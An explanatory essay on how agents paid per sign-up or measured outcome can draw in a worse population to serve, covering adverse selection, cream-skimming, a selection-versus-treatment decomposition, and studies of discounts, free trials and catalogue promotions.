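# When reward-maximizing agents select a worse population to serve

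## Background: the people served depend on the agent's choices

A company that sells subscriptions may pay an outside marketer a fixed fee for every new subscriber. The marketer decides how large a discount to offer, where to advertise and which audiences to approach, and these choices affect who signs up. A steep discount on a coupon site attracts different people than a full-price offer in a trade magazine. The two groups stay for different lengths of time and cost different amounts to serve, but the marketer earns the same fee for each person. If the easiest subscribers to find are those who cancel after a month, the marketer earns the most by signing up many of them, and the number of new subscribers rises while the company's business gets worse.

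The marketer in this example is an *agent*, a person or system that chooses offers, approvals or service to maximize a measured quantity called the *reward*. The company is the *operator*. The agent acts on the company's behalf, and the reward should represent the company's real aim. The *population served* consists of the people who accept an offer, pass any checks and stay. Each of them has a *type*, a lasting trait that affects their value or cost, such as how reliably a borrower repays or how often a policyholder falls ill. The agent or the operator may be unable to observe this trait.

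An agent can be a salesperson, a clinic, a firm or a piece of software. In online advertising it is now often software. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes one example, Meta's automated advertising system. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and the advertising material, and the system decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. An advertiser that chooses customer leads as its objective still sets the price of its own product, but the system makes much of the choice of who hears about it.

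Many goods, such as a tin of paint, cost the seller the same whoever buys them. Finkelstein (2025), in *Asymmetric Information*, a set of lecture notes on the economics of insurance, calls markets "selection markets" when the seller's costs depend on which consumers buy. Insurance and credit are the standard examples, and a subscription with a free trial has the same feature.

### Adverse selection, moral hazard and cream-skimming

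The classic account of how an offer can attract the wrong people is the economist George Akerlof's (1970) model of used-car sales in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Owners know from driving their cars whether they are good, but buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars must therefore sell at the same price, and at that price the owners of the best cars would rather keep them. In Akerlof's worked example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. A higher price brings out better cars, but buyers still value the average car at less than the price. No cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

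The general name for this is *adverse selection*, in which terms or rules disproportionately attract people who are worse for the party offering them, because their type is hidden or not reflected in the price. Insurers and lenders face the same problem as Akerlof's car buyer. Akerlof argued that when the premium for medical insurance rises, the people who still want it are those who are increasingly sure they will need it, which they can judge better than the company can. In the extreme case, no policy sells at any price. His other example is rural India, where village moneylenders charged 15 to 50 per cent while the large city banks charged 6 to 10. A middleman who borrowed at the city rate and lent at the village rate was apt to lose money despite the difference, because he lacked the moneylender's personal knowledge of the borrowers and tended to attract all the bad ones.

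Selection can also favor the party making the offer. Finkelstein's notes cover *advantageous selection*, in which the most cautious people are the most willing to pay for insurance and also have the lowest expected claims. Whether selection is adverse or advantageous in a given market is an empirical question.

*Moral hazard* differs from adverse selection, though both can produce the same pattern in the accounts. In adverse selection the terms change who comes, while in moral hazard they change how people behave once they hold them. Finkelstein summarizes the distinction as hidden types versus hidden actions. Suppose a lender finds that borrowers on higher interest rates default more often. Karlan and Zinman (2009) point out in *Observing Unobservables* that this could be because people who were already likely to default are more willing to accept a high rate before signing, or because a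 high rate gives any borrower more reason to default afterward. A lender that confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy, since better screening of applicants does little about borrowers who default because of the rate itself.

The same distinction applies well beyond contracts. A *selection effect* is a change in results that arises because different people are served, and a *treatment effect* is a change that arises because the same people behave or fare differently. Advertisers have trouble separating the two when they compare two advertisements on a large platform. Although the comparison resembles an experiment, the platform's algorithm shows each advertisement to a different mix of users, which it optimizes separately and which the advertiser cannot see. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that the result then mixes the effect of the advertisement's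 content with the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience. One advertisement may therefore perform better only because the algorithm showed it to more receptive users.

Types and actions can overlap. Some people choose a generous insurance plan because they expect to use more care once they have it, much as people with large appetites seek out all-you-can-eat restaurants (the analogy is Finkelstein's). This is selection based on how people expect to respond to the plan's terms. The distinction still holds, because we can ask whether a figure changed because the group was made up of different people or because people behaved differently.

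In *cream-skimming*, the agent chooses people who score well on the measure and passes over those the service was meant for. The agent may know people's types, and often this knowledge is the problem because it lets the agent select. Akerlof gives an example of this too, in which group medical insurance in the United States came through employers. People generally need adequate health to hold a job, so the insurers were selecting the healthy, and cover was least available to those who needed it most. He described the companies as doing their own "adverse selection", but "cream-skimming" is the better term because the selection worked in the companies' favour.

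The term "cream skimming" is common in the study of public job training, where it means that a training centre serves the people who will raise its measured performance instead of those who can expect to benefit most in the long run. Under two successive federal programmes, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) and the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), American centres had performance standards that linked recognition, and sometimes money, to their trainees' outcomes. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) describes this arrangement as a principal-agent problem, in which one party tries to get another to act on its preferences. Here politicians are the operator and the centre is the agent.

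### What "worse" means

A population is worse when serving it advances the operator's real aim less than serving another population that the agent could have drawn in, accepted or kept. It can be worse because its members cost more than they bring in. A business would naturally measure this by *lifetime value*, the discounted profit it expects from a customer over the whole relationship, which is negative for a subscriber who takes a costly welcome gift and leaves. A population can also be worse because its members need the service less than the people the agent passed over, even if they are cheap to serve, pleasant and successful.

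A hypothetical example shows how a good score can hide this second kind of loss. A training centre has one place left and two applicants. The first has a 90 per cent chance of being in work next year, with or without the course. The second has a 20 per cent chance without the course and a 50 per cent chance with it. A centre that chooses applicants to maximize its record takes the first, which adds 0.9 of an expected job to the record but nothing to employment. Taking the second would add only 0.5 to the record but would raise expected employment by 0.3 of a job.

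Whether the operator loses anything still depends on what it wanted. Heckman and colleagues consider a simple case where training raises everyone's earnings by the same amount. The total gain is then the same whoever gets the places, and a centre rewarded for outcomes fills them with the people who would have earned most anyway. This satisfies a politician who cares only about the total gain, but it is nearly the opposite of what a politician who wanted to reach the lowest earners intended. If gains instead vary from person to person and are unrelated to what people would have earned without training, the total gain is also smaller than it could be, because the centre gives up some of it to select people who will have higher earnings after training.

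Evidence from the JTPA programme fits the milder case better. In a later chapter of the same book, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used data from an experimental evaluation at 16 of the programme's more than 600 centres. They found little sign that cream-skimming made the training less efficient, and if anything it may have helped slightly. So cream-skimming does not by itself show that an operator has done badly. A critic also has to say which aim the selection serves poorly, and in job training that is probably fairness to the least employable.

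A population is therefore "worse" only relative to the operator's purpose, and the word is not a judgment of the people in it. A healthy forty-year-old is an excellent customer for a private insurer but a poor choice for a place in a clinic for the chronically ill. People in a worse population also need not have done anything wrong. A sixty-seven-year-old who applies for medical insurance is not cheating anyone, and a subscriber who cancels at the end of a free month is doing what the offer allows.

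### How an agent shapes the population

An agent affects who is in the population it serves through whom it attracts, accepts and keeps. An insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes describes much the same thing from the customer's side. According to the textbook, adverse selection is possible whenever people are free to buy or not, to choose their plan, and "to persist or to discontinue".

Attraction works through prices, channels, audiences and wording. The agent does not need to know anything about individuals, because people sort themselves by deciding whether to respond. This sorting is easy to overlook because it is over before anyone counts applicants. Heckman and colleagues leave it out of their model for simplicity, assuming that a centre can pick anyone who is eligible, but they note that performance standards might well affect a centre's marketing and outreach, and so who applies.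 An auditor who examined only the centre's decisions on applications would miss this effect.

At the acceptance stage, the agent approves people, refuses them or puts them on a waiting list. Much depends on how hard the agent tries and on *screening*, the design of offers or checks that tell people of different types apart. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, isolated this stage in an experiment with loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers made 14,675 decisions on real loan applications under randomly assigned pay schemes. Officers who earned a bonus for volume approved more loans, and of lower average quality, than officers whose bonus for a loan depended on its repayment. Profit per loan fell by up to 5 per cent of the median loan size. The pay scheme could not have changed who applied, so the loss came from which applications the officers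 approved. Officers paid for volume still rejected some applications, and the researchers take this as a sign that concern for career or reputation held them back somewhat.

Retention is the slowest way an operator's choices change the population it serves. Renewal prices, the quality of service and the effort spent on complaints all influence who stays. *Adverse retention* occurs when the people who are worse for the operator stay while the better ones leave. The textbook that Akerlof quotes gives the example of term insurance, where premiums rise as policyholders age. Healthy policyholders may drop their cover, and the insurer then gets more claims than it planned for from those who remain, even though it has taken on nobody new.

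### Why the reward can miss the change

None of this would do much harm if the reward fell whenever the population got worse, but the reward does not always fall, for three common reasons.

One is that the harm appears after the agent has been rewarded. A marketer collects the fee on the day of the sign-up, and a loan officer with a volume bonus collects it long before the first missed payment. Operators often have good reasons to measure early. Results that arrive years later do little to motivate or inform anyone, as Heckman and colleagues observe, and a proper estimate of a programme's effect is slow, expensive and open to dispute. Most training programmes therefore check whether people have a job soon after they finish. Under this measure, a centre hurts its results by admitting an applicant who wants help to earn a school-equivalency certificate and then start a two-year vocational course,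 since she will have little to show when employment is measured. It does better by admitting someone who will find a well-paid job a week or two sooner with its help and gain nothing else. In the JTPA data, Heckman and colleagues found that short-run outcomes did not predict long-run gains and in some cases were negatively related to them.

The cost may also fall on someone else. Loan officers decide on loans far larger than any penalty a bank could enforce against them, so the bank bears nearly all of the loss when a loan goes bad. Cole and colleagues found that officers with strong incentives to approve loans also gave applications more favourable internal risk ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. A bank that relied on those ratings could end up with a poorer set of loans that looked safer. In other cases the operator bears none of the cost.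 People whom a private insurer declines still fall ill, and either somebody else pays for their care or they go without.

Finally, the reward may not count people who left or whom the agent refused. Suppose a service has ten customers, six of whom rate it 8 out of 10 and four of whom rate it 3. The average is 6. If the four unhappy customers leave, the average rises to 8, although nobody is more satisfied than before. An employment rate that covers only a programme's participants similarly leaves out applicants whom the centre turned away. Some JTPA and WIA measures were narrower still, averaging earnings only over participants who had found work. Under such a measure, a centre's average is higher if a trainee stays unemployed than if the trainee takes a badly paid job.

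## How a higher reward can come with a worse population

Sorting the people served into types makes it possible to measure selection and treatment effects separately. For each type *i*, pᵢ is its share of the people served, rᵢ is the reward per person, and vᵢ is each person's actual value to the operator. The average reward is the sum of pᵢ × rᵢ over all types, and the average value is the sum of pᵢ × vᵢ.

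### Separating selection from treatment

Suppose the shares move from pᵢ to pᵢ′ and the recorded results from rᵢ to rᵢ′. The change in the average reward is exactly

Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × rᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ × (rᵢ′ − rᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the *selection part*, the change the new shares would have produced if each type's results had stayed the same. The right-hand sum is the *treatment part*, the change in each type's results, weighted by the new shares. Replacing r with v gives the same split for the average value.

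The method dates from 1955, when the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to find how much of the gap between two populations' death rates comes from differences in their ages. Economists developed a similar method for wage gaps in the 1970s without knowing of hers, as Oaxaca and Sierminska recount in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025). Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that both methods rest on the product rule for differences. He also points out that the split only describes a change. Calling the selection part an *effect* of selection requires an assumption about what would otherwise have happened, such as that each type's results do not depend on who else is in the group. The types must also be defined narrowly enough. If the "loyal" customers who come for a discount are a little less loyal than the earlier ones, the fall in value per loyal customer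 will look like a treatment effect even though it comes from selection.

Lazear used real data to separate the two at Safelite, an American company that installs car windows. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about 20 dollars a window, with a guaranteed minimum of about 11 dollars an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per installer was 36 per cent higher under piece rates, after allowing for the month and year. When he compared each installer only with the same installer's earlier record, the gain was 20 per cent, which is the treatment part. He put much of the rest down to selection, since piece rates made the most productive installers more inclined to stay and helped the company to hire others like them. Some of it could also reflect the order of the switch, if Safelite moved its best installers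 first. (The published version, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), puts the total at 44 per cent. The working paper's figure is a difference in logarithms, which converts to a rise of about 43 per cent.)

Selection helped Safelite because the installers who raised measured output were also the ones the company wanted. The failure occurs when the change in shares raises the average reward but lowers the average value, making the selection part positive for r and negative for v. With two types, this happens exactly when the reward and the true value rank them in opposite orders. The selection part is then the change in one type's share multiplied by the difference between the types, and the change in share is the same for r and v, so only the sign of the difference can vary. The two applicants to the training centre were such a case, because the one with the better job prospects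 would have gained nothing from the course.

With three or more types, a reward can rank the types correctly and still rise as the population gets worse. Suppose the reward gives three types 0, 1 and 10 points and their true values are 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but the reward badly undervalues the middle type. If the middle type's share falls by 20 percentage points and the other two gain 10 points each, the average reward rises by 0.8 and the average value falls by 0.8. A shared ranking guarantees that the two averages rise together only if all the shifts in share are from lower-ranked types to higher-ranked ones.

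### A discount that doubles sign-ups and loses money

Many agents are rewarded for a total, such as the number of sign-ups. The same split applies to totals if we replace each type's share with the number of people of that type. A total depends on whether each additional person adds to it or subtracts from it, and each sign-up adds one to the count regardless of who the person is.

A hypothetical subscription company's marketer contacts 10,000 loyal people and 10,000 bargain-seekers. At full price, 4 per cent of the loyal people and 1 per cent of the bargain-seekers sign up. A 30-dollar discount raises these rates to 5 and 6 per cent. Not counting any discount, a loyal customer is worth 120 dollars to the company, while a bargain-seeking customer costs it 15 dollars.

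| | Full price | 30-dollar discount |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 400 | 500 |
| Bargain-seekers | 100 | 600 |
| All sign-ups | 500 | 1,100 |
| Value of each loyal customer | $120 | $90 |
| Value of each bargain-seeker | −$15 | −$45 |
| Total value | $46,500 | $18,000 |

Sign-ups more than double, and the company loses 28,500 dollars of value. If the marketer earns 20 dollars per sign-up, their income rises from 10,000 to 22,000 dollars, which is more than the new and old customers are worth together.

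The loss combines three effects. The company gives 30 dollars each to the 500 people who would have come anyway, which costs 15,000 dollars. It gains 100 loyal customers worth 90 dollars each, or 9,000 dollars in total. It also gains 500 bargain-seekers, who cost it 45 dollars each, or 22,500 dollars in total. The change in who signs up accounts for 13,500 dollars of the loss, and the price cut for people who would have come anyway accounts for the other 15,000.

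Even if no bargain-seekers had signed up, the discount would have lost money, though only 3,000 dollars: it brought in 9,000 dollars from extra loyal customers but gave 12,000 dollars to the 400 who were coming already. With 600 bargain-seekers signed up, the discount would break even only if about 8.2 per cent of the loyal people signed up, roughly double the rate at full price.

These figures value the newcomers at the discounted price. Valuing them at full price, as the formula above does, changes the result for selection. The extra loyal customers would bring 12,000 dollars and the extra bargain-seekers would cost 7,500, so selection would appear to have gained the company 4,500 dollars. The discount, now counted for all 1,100 customers, would account for a loss of 33,000. Kitagawa's formula averages the old and new figures and gives losses of 4,500 dollars for selection and 24,000 for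 the discount. All three versions give the same total loss of 28,500 dollars. The discounted values are the right ones for a company deciding whether to offer the discount, because the 600 newcomers would not have paid full price.

Average value per customer falls from 93 dollars to about 16. The discount accounts for 30 dollars of the fall and the changed mix of customers for the other 47. The split is the same whichever effect is calculated first, because the discount takes the same amount off both types of customer. An analyst who re-weighted the new results to the old mix of 80 per cent loyal customers would find a fall of only 30 dollars.

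### When a better offer improves the mix

The discount raised sign-ups by 25 per cent among loyal people and by 500 per cent among bargain-seekers. *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) shows that whether a better offer improves the mix depends on how these percentage increases compare. The paper studies recruitment, where a firm makes the offer to workers instead of customers.

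In the model, a firm advertises a fixed number of identical jobs with a contract that sets pay for each level of output. Workers are either skilled or unskilled, and each knows their own type but the firm does not. Skilled workers find effort less costly, so any contract that rewards output is worth more to them. Each worker also has an *outside option*, the best alternative to this job. Outside options vary within each type and are, if anything, better for the skilled. Workers apply if the job is worth at least as much to them as their outside option. The firm then gives applicants a test that skilled workers pass more often, and hires at random among those who pass. The hired workers then decide how hard to work.

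Let *H* be the fraction of all skilled workers who apply and *L* the fraction of all unskilled workers who apply. The share of skilled workers among those hired also depends on how common skill is and on how well the test works, but a new contract changes neither of these. The share therefore rises exactly when the ratio *H*/*L* rises, which means that

Δ*H*/*H* > Δ*L*/*L*

The percentage rise in skilled applicants must exceed the percentage rise in unskilled ones. The offer can attract more skilled people than before, and can even attract more skilled people than unskilled ones, without meeting this condition.

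The quality of the test makes no difference to the direction of the change. Suppose the subscription company adds a check that 90 per cent of loyal customers and 30 per cent of bargain-seekers pass. Without the check, the discount cuts the loyal share from 80 to 45 per cent. With it, the loyal share of those who pass still falls, but by less, from 92 to 71 per cent. The overall pass rate also drops, from 78 to 57 per cent. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that the pass rate always moves in the same direction as the mix, provided each type's chance of passing stays the same.

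### Why outside options matter

How strongly a type responds to a better offer depends on how many people of that type are on the point of accepting, compared with how many have accepted already. Economists measure this with the *reverse hazard rate*. If G(u) is the fraction of a type whose outside option is worth no more than u, and g(u) is the density of outside options at u, the reverse hazard rate is

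ρ(u) = g(u) / G(u)

The reverse hazard rate for a type of worker is the percentage by which applications from that type rise for each small unit of extra payoff. A small change to a contract improves the mix of applicants exactly when the skilled workers' gain times their reverse hazard rate is greater than the unskilled workers' gain times their reverse hazard rate.

A new contract can therefore benefit skilled workers more than unskilled workers and still worsen the mix of applicants. Suppose outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for both types, and the job is worth 60 to a skilled worker and 20 to an unskilled one. Then 60 per cent of the skilled and 20 per cent of the unskilled apply. A new contract adds 12 to the skilled workers' payoff and 6 to the unskilled workers'. Applications rise to 72 per cent of the skilled and 26 per cent of the unskilled, increases of 20 and 30 per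 cent. The skilled gained twice as much, but their applications grew proportionally less because a larger share of them were already applying.

A flat discount is like a rise in base pay because it is worth the same to everyone, so the gains cancel out and only the reverse hazard rates matter. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show that if both types have the same outside options, higher base pay worsens the mix whenever the reverse hazard rate falls as the payoff rises. This holds for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential, so a flat incentive can bring in the wrong people under ordinary conditions. The people who value the product most are mostly customers already, so the discount mainly attracts people who value it less.

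### Steeper incentives can make the mix worse

Firms often raise commissions or bonuses in the belief that stronger rewards for output attract better workers. An earlier version of the paper, Castro-Pires and Georgiadis's *Incentives and Selection* (2025), examines whether this is true in general. It defines a steepening of incentives as any change to the contract that increases the reward for extra effort at every level of effort. It proves that for every contract, and every small steepening that moves both types' payoffs in the same direction, there are outside options under which the mix of workers gets worse. The 2026 version does not require a steepening, so the result covers any small change that makes both types better off or both worse off.

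The proof constructs outside options for which the reverse hazard rate falls very quickly as the payoff rises. Suppose the job is worth 40 units more to skilled workers than to unskilled ones, while their outside options are only 10 units better. With a moderate spread of outside options (a scale of 10 units in the proof's Gumbel distribution), an extra unit of payoff raises skilled applications by about a twentieth of the percentage by which it raises unskilled ones. Skilled workers' payoff would therefore have to rise about twenty times as much as unskilled workers' to keep the mix unchanged. Narrowing the spread can make this imbalance large enough to outweigh any advantage that the new contract gives skilled workers.

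The result shows that a higher commission can worsen a firm's staff, but not how likely this is. A firm that knows nothing about its applicants' alternatives therefore cannot assume that a higher commission will either improve or worsen its staff. *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* (2025), an account of the research in the business-school magazine Kellogg Insight, gives a slightly misleading explanation. It attributes the problem to skilled workers' better job opportunities, which make them scarce among applicants. Scarcity by itself helps a higher commission improve the staff, because when few skilled people apply, each additional one is a larger percentage increase. For a contract that benefits both types, the proof uses a case in which skilled workers are already more likely than unskilled ones to apply.

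The 2025 version also contains a partial converse for small steepenings of incentives that would leave every worker better off even without a change in effort. Such a steepening improves the mix for any effort costs if the skilled workers' reverse hazard rate at any payoff is at least as high as the unskilled workers' rate at any equal or lower payoff. Skilled workers gain more from steeper pay, and under this condition they also respond at least as strongly to each unit of gain. If the condition fails, the mix gets worse for some effort costs. The condition is demanding because, when both types have the same outside options, it requires a reverse hazard rate that never falls as the payoff rises, which rules out the normal and exponential distributions.

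A firm can avoid the uncertainty by making skilled workers better off and unskilled workers worse off, since the mix then improves whatever their outside options are. The obvious way is to raise the commission and cut base pay, but to choose the right cut the firm needs to know how much each type produces and how much workers dislike risk. If the cut is too small, both types gain, and if it is too large, both lose. Workers may also resist the cut. Safelite first planned to lower its wage floor by 30 per cent, but kept the old floor because it feared that workers would leave or form a union.

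Keeping the guaranteed wage did not worsen the selection of workers at Safelite, and Lazear's model suggests why. Installers whose output was too low to benefit from piece rates received the guaranteed wage, so the job became no more attractive to the least able, while the most able could earn more. In a footnote, Lazear warned that if every worker had preferred the piece rate to the guarantee, the scheme might have attracted new workers of very low ability, and average quality could have fallen.

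In their slides on *Incentives and Selection*, Castro-Pires and Georgiadis note that the theorems assume only two types of worker, outside options that do not respond to what the firm does, and a firm that never runs short of applicants. They add that large changes to a contract require further assumptions. The assumption about applicants matters for the subscription company because an employer with a fixed number of jobs wants the best possible mix, while a company that can serve everyone who signs up may gain from a worse mix.

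### When selection does no harm

If bargain-seekers had been worth 50 dollars each at full price instead of minus 15, the discount would have worsened the mix by just as much, but total value would have risen from 53,000 to 57,000 dollars, because each bargain-seeker would still have brought in 20 dollars after the discount. Conversely, if the discount had raised loyal sign-ups by 25 per cent and bargain-seekers' by only 10 per cent, the mix would have improved slightly while total value fell to about 40,000 dollars, mostly because the discount also went to people who would have signed up anyway. An operator can use the percentage condition to predict which way the mix will move, but also needs the cost of the discount and the value of each newcomer to predict whether the offer will raise total value.

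Selection does not hurt the average when prices match costs, because the operator then earns the same from every type. In the profit calculation of Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, the selection effect is the change in the share of skilled workers multiplied by the difference in profit between a skilled and an unskilled worker, so it is zero when both are equally profitable. An insurer that could charge each customer the expected cost of their claims plus a fixed margin would, like the seller of paint, have no reason to care who bought the policy.

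There is no conflict over the mix of two types if the reward and the true value rank them in the same order. When the reward and the value are totals over the population, each newcomer must raise both or neither. Paying the agent a fee for every sign-up meets this test only if every customer is worth having on the terms that brought them in, and even then the agent may give discounts to people who would have signed up without them.

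Whether an agent is rewarded for an average or a total also affects whom it wants to serve. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses a hospital that can choose which patients to treat. Suppose it has three kinds of patients, with 100 of each. The healthiest have a 96 per cent chance of survival without surgery and 95 per cent with it. Surgery raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent for the moderately ill, and from 40 to 60 per cent for the sickest.

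A hospital rewarded for average survival among the patients it treats will operate only on the healthiest, and can expect to lose one life by doing so. If it is rewarded for the average *improvement* in survival, it will operate only on the moderately ill and save 30 lives. It will leave the sickest untreated because they would lower its average, although surgery would save 20 of them. Only a reward for total improvement leads it to treat both the moderately ill and the sickest, which saves 50 lives.

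Wang and colleagues prove each result in general form. The loss from rewarding average outcomes can be arbitrarily large. Rewarding the average improvement never does worse than treating nobody, but it can forgo much of the possible benefit. Rewarding the total improvement makes the agent's best choice the same as the operator's, provided the operator can estimate without bias how patients would have fared untreated and can see every trait the agent bases its choices on. An agent that knows more about its patients than the operator can still gain by choosing among them.

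## What happened to customers won with discounts, free trials and referrals

The subscription example was hypothetical, but marketing researchers have followed real customers for months or years after a discount, a free trial or a friend's recommendation brought them in. Some offers won customers worth less than half as much as other customers, while some won better ones. It is often unclear how much of the difference is a selection effect and how much is a treatment effect.

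### Discounts on newspapers and groceries

Lewis (2006), in *Customer acquisition promotions and customer asset value*, found much the same pattern as in the subscription example. He studied 1,578 subscribers to a large city newspaper that cost about $2.40 a week. The newspaper gave 1,204 of them an initial discount of up to $1.25 a week, then asked them to renew at full price. Lewis estimated that about 70 per cent of those who started at full price renewed, compared with about 35 per cent of those who started with a dollar off. After ten months, more than half of the first group still took the newspaper, but only a fifth of the second did.

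Lewis then converted these lengths of stay into revenue. A subscriber who started at full price would bring in about 280 dollars, and one who started with 35 per cent off about 150 dollars, roughly half as much. The ratio depends on how the model handles long stays. A simpler model, in which subscribers are equally likely to cancel however long they have stayed, gives 290 and 60 dollars. Lewis preferred the more flexible model behind the first estimates because cancellations level off among long-standing subscribers.

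He found a similar gap among 2,862 people who placed their first order with an online grocer in the same quarter. About a quarter of them had received between 5 and 25 dollars off that order. Roughly 40 per cent of full-price customers ordered again within the next three quarters, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of those who got 10 dollars off. A full-price customer was expected to bring in 360 dollars in long-term revenue, and a customer won with 12 dollars off about half that.

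Lewis explains the gap by uncertainty. People who have never taken the newspaper do not know how much it is worth to them until they try it. Suppose a subscription term costs 3 dollars, and the newspaper is worth either 4 dollars or 1 dollar a term to a given reader. Readers who like it renew for four more terms and gain 1 dollar each term, and the others cancel. For a reader with probability *q* of liking it, the first term is worth 1 + 3*q* dollars on average, and the later terms add 4*q*. A trial is worthwhile if 1 + 7*q* is more than the introductory price. At 3 dollars, people try the newspaper if they have at least a 29 per cent chance of liking it. At 2 dollars, a 14 per cent chance is enough. The discount adds the people in between, most of whom will cancel, so the renewal rate falls even though none of them set out to exploit the offer. In Lewis's account, deep discounts also attract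 people who already know that they would never pay the full price.

If uncertainty were the whole explanation, the initial discount should stop mattering once people had renewed at full price, since by then they would know that the newspaper was worth it to them. This nearly happened at the newspaper, where renewing customers who had started with 35 per cent off were worth only about 10 per cent less than the others who renewed. At the grocer the gap persisted. Repeat customers were worth about 475 dollars if they had started with 10 dollars off and 875 dollars if they had paid full price. Lewis attributes this to the grocer's changing weekly promotions, which let bargain hunters come back without ever paying the usual prices. Part of the remaining gap could also be a treatment effect, since customers may decide that they bought because of the deal rather than the product's quality, or come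 to see the discounted price as normal.

Neither set of records shows how much of the gap comes from selection. The newspaper had approached its discounted subscribers, while the full-price subscribers had contacted the newspaper and were probably already keener. Among the discounted subscribers alone, Lewis still found that larger discounts went with fewer renewals. The grocer used a better design, assigning its discounts at random among people who clicked on a banner advertisement, but the full-price customers may have arrived by other routes. Lewis also had no information on people who ignored the discounts, so he could not tell how many extra customers the discounts brought in. If a discounted customer is worth half as much as a full-price one, the offer has to at least double the number of new customers before the company gains.

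### Three free months of television

In *The Challenge of Retaining Customers Acquired with Free Trials*, Datta, Foubert and Van Heerde (2015) studied a large European digital television provider. For ten months the company offered a three-month free trial alongside its regular twelve-month contract. A trial turned into a paid contract unless the customer returned the equipment in time. The data covered 12,612 customers who had joined through the trial and 3,900 who had joined through a regular contract. By the end of the study, 48 per cent of the trial customers and 34 per cent of the regular customers had left.

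Datta and colleagues simulated three years of revenue and costs with a statistical model of how customers used and cancelled the service. A trial customer had a lifetime value of about 101 euros, 59 per cent less than a regular customer's value of about 245 euros. Revenue differed less, at 282 euros against 429, or 34 per cent. The company spent a little over 180 euros on winning and keeping either kind of customer, so the 34 per cent loss of revenue removed more than half of the value.

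It is tempting to read the 59 per cent as the size of a selection effect, but Datta and colleagues designed their analysis to remove selection. They wanted to know whether joining through a trial itself leaves customers less committed. They corrected for selection in two ways:

- **A joint model.** They estimated who takes the trial together with how long people stay and how much they use the service. The model allows for unrecorded traits that affect both.
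- **Matching.** They estimated each customer's probability of joining through the trial from age, household size, income, date of joining and exposure to the company's marketing. They then paired each trial customer with the regular customer who was most similar in this probability and in marketing exposure. This produced 12,610 pairs, so many of the 3,900 regular customers must have served as a match several times.

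Under both methods, trial customers were less inclined to stay. If the corrections had worked perfectly, the whole difference would be a treatment effect. They probably did not, because matching can balance customers only on what the company recorded, and it did not record how much they wanted the service. Datta and colleagues suspect that the trial attracted both people with real doubts about the service and people who would have subscribed anyway and took the trial for the free months. The simulation also appears to average over the company's actual customers rather than the matched pairs, which would reintroduce recorded differences such as age. The 59 per cent is therefore probably a mixture of selection and treatment effects in unknown proportions.

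The figure also leaves out everyone who quit in the first three months, nearly a third of the trial customers and about a fifth of the regular ones. A marketer paid per sign-up would have earned a fee for each of these customers.

However, the simulation assumes that the company markets equally to both groups after they join. In practice, the company contacted trial customers about twice as often, and the model predicted very similar retention rates for the two groups after the trial. Trial customers also responded more strongly to direct marketing. A one per cent increase raised their lifetime value by 0.41 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent for regular customers. An operator that wins hesitant customers can therefore recover some of their value by working harder to keep them.

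An experiment with software trials is more favourable to rewarding sign-ups. Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, analysed data from a leading software company that randomly gave new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days and followed them for two years. Giving everyone 7 days produced 5.6 per cent more paid subscriptions than giving everyone 30. Users with longer trials used the software more in total, which was associated with more subscriptions, but they also tended to stop using it long before the trial ended, which was associated with fewer. The idle period mattered more, especially for beginners.

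The researchers then trained an algorithm to choose each user's trial length to maximize subscriptions. They tested it on separate data from the experiment, using only users who happened to have received the length the algorithm would have chosen. Subscriptions were 6.8 per cent higher than with 30 days for everyone, customers stayed subscribed 8 per cent longer, and revenue was 11.6 per cent higher. The algorithm did better on the two longer-term measures than versions trained directly on subscription length or revenue. Those measures were harder to learn from because they vary more from person to person and the company had fewer observations of them.

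In this study, an algorithm rewarded for sign-ups did not win worse customers, but the conditions favoured that result. A sign-up meant a paid subscription, not the start of a trial, so people who only wanted free software did not count. Serving one more user also cost the company almost nothing, so hardly any subscriber could lose it money.

### Catalogue experiments with the opposite result

Three randomized experiments provide the strongest evidence against the idea that discounts attract low-value customers. Anderson and Simester (2004), in *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, worked with a mail-order company that sold about 450 durable products similar in many ways to books or software. For each experiment, the company printed two versions of a catalogue that differed only in the discounts on some items, which averaged about 30 per cent in one version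 and 60 per cent in the other. It mailed the versions to randomly chosen people, sent the buyers from both groups the same later catalogues, and recorded their purchases for about two years.

One experiment used established customers, and the other two used people from rented mailing lists who had never bought from the company. Each table cell gives the result for the smaller discount, then for the deeper one. Later spending by new customers is the number of items they bought multiplied by the average price.

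| | Established customers | New customers, original test | New customers, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who received a catalogue | 56,466 | 297,405 | 244,621 |
| Share who bought from it | 2.02%, 3.19% | 0.20%, 0.38% | 0.23%, 0.40% |
| Items each buyer bought later | 7.67, 6.89 | 1.59, 1.82 | 0.99, 1.33 |
| Average price of those items | $95.51, $84.86 | $95.94, $92.30 | $106.36, $95.49 |
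| Later spending per buyer | $734, $585 | $153, $168 | $105, $127 |

Established customers who bought at the deeper discount later spent 20 per cent less than those who bought at the smaller one. New customers who bought at the deeper discount later spent more, by 10 per cent in the original test and 21 per cent in the repeat. Anderson and Simester ran the repeat because the rise in the number of items new customers bought was marginally significant in the original test. The rise was clear in the repeat.

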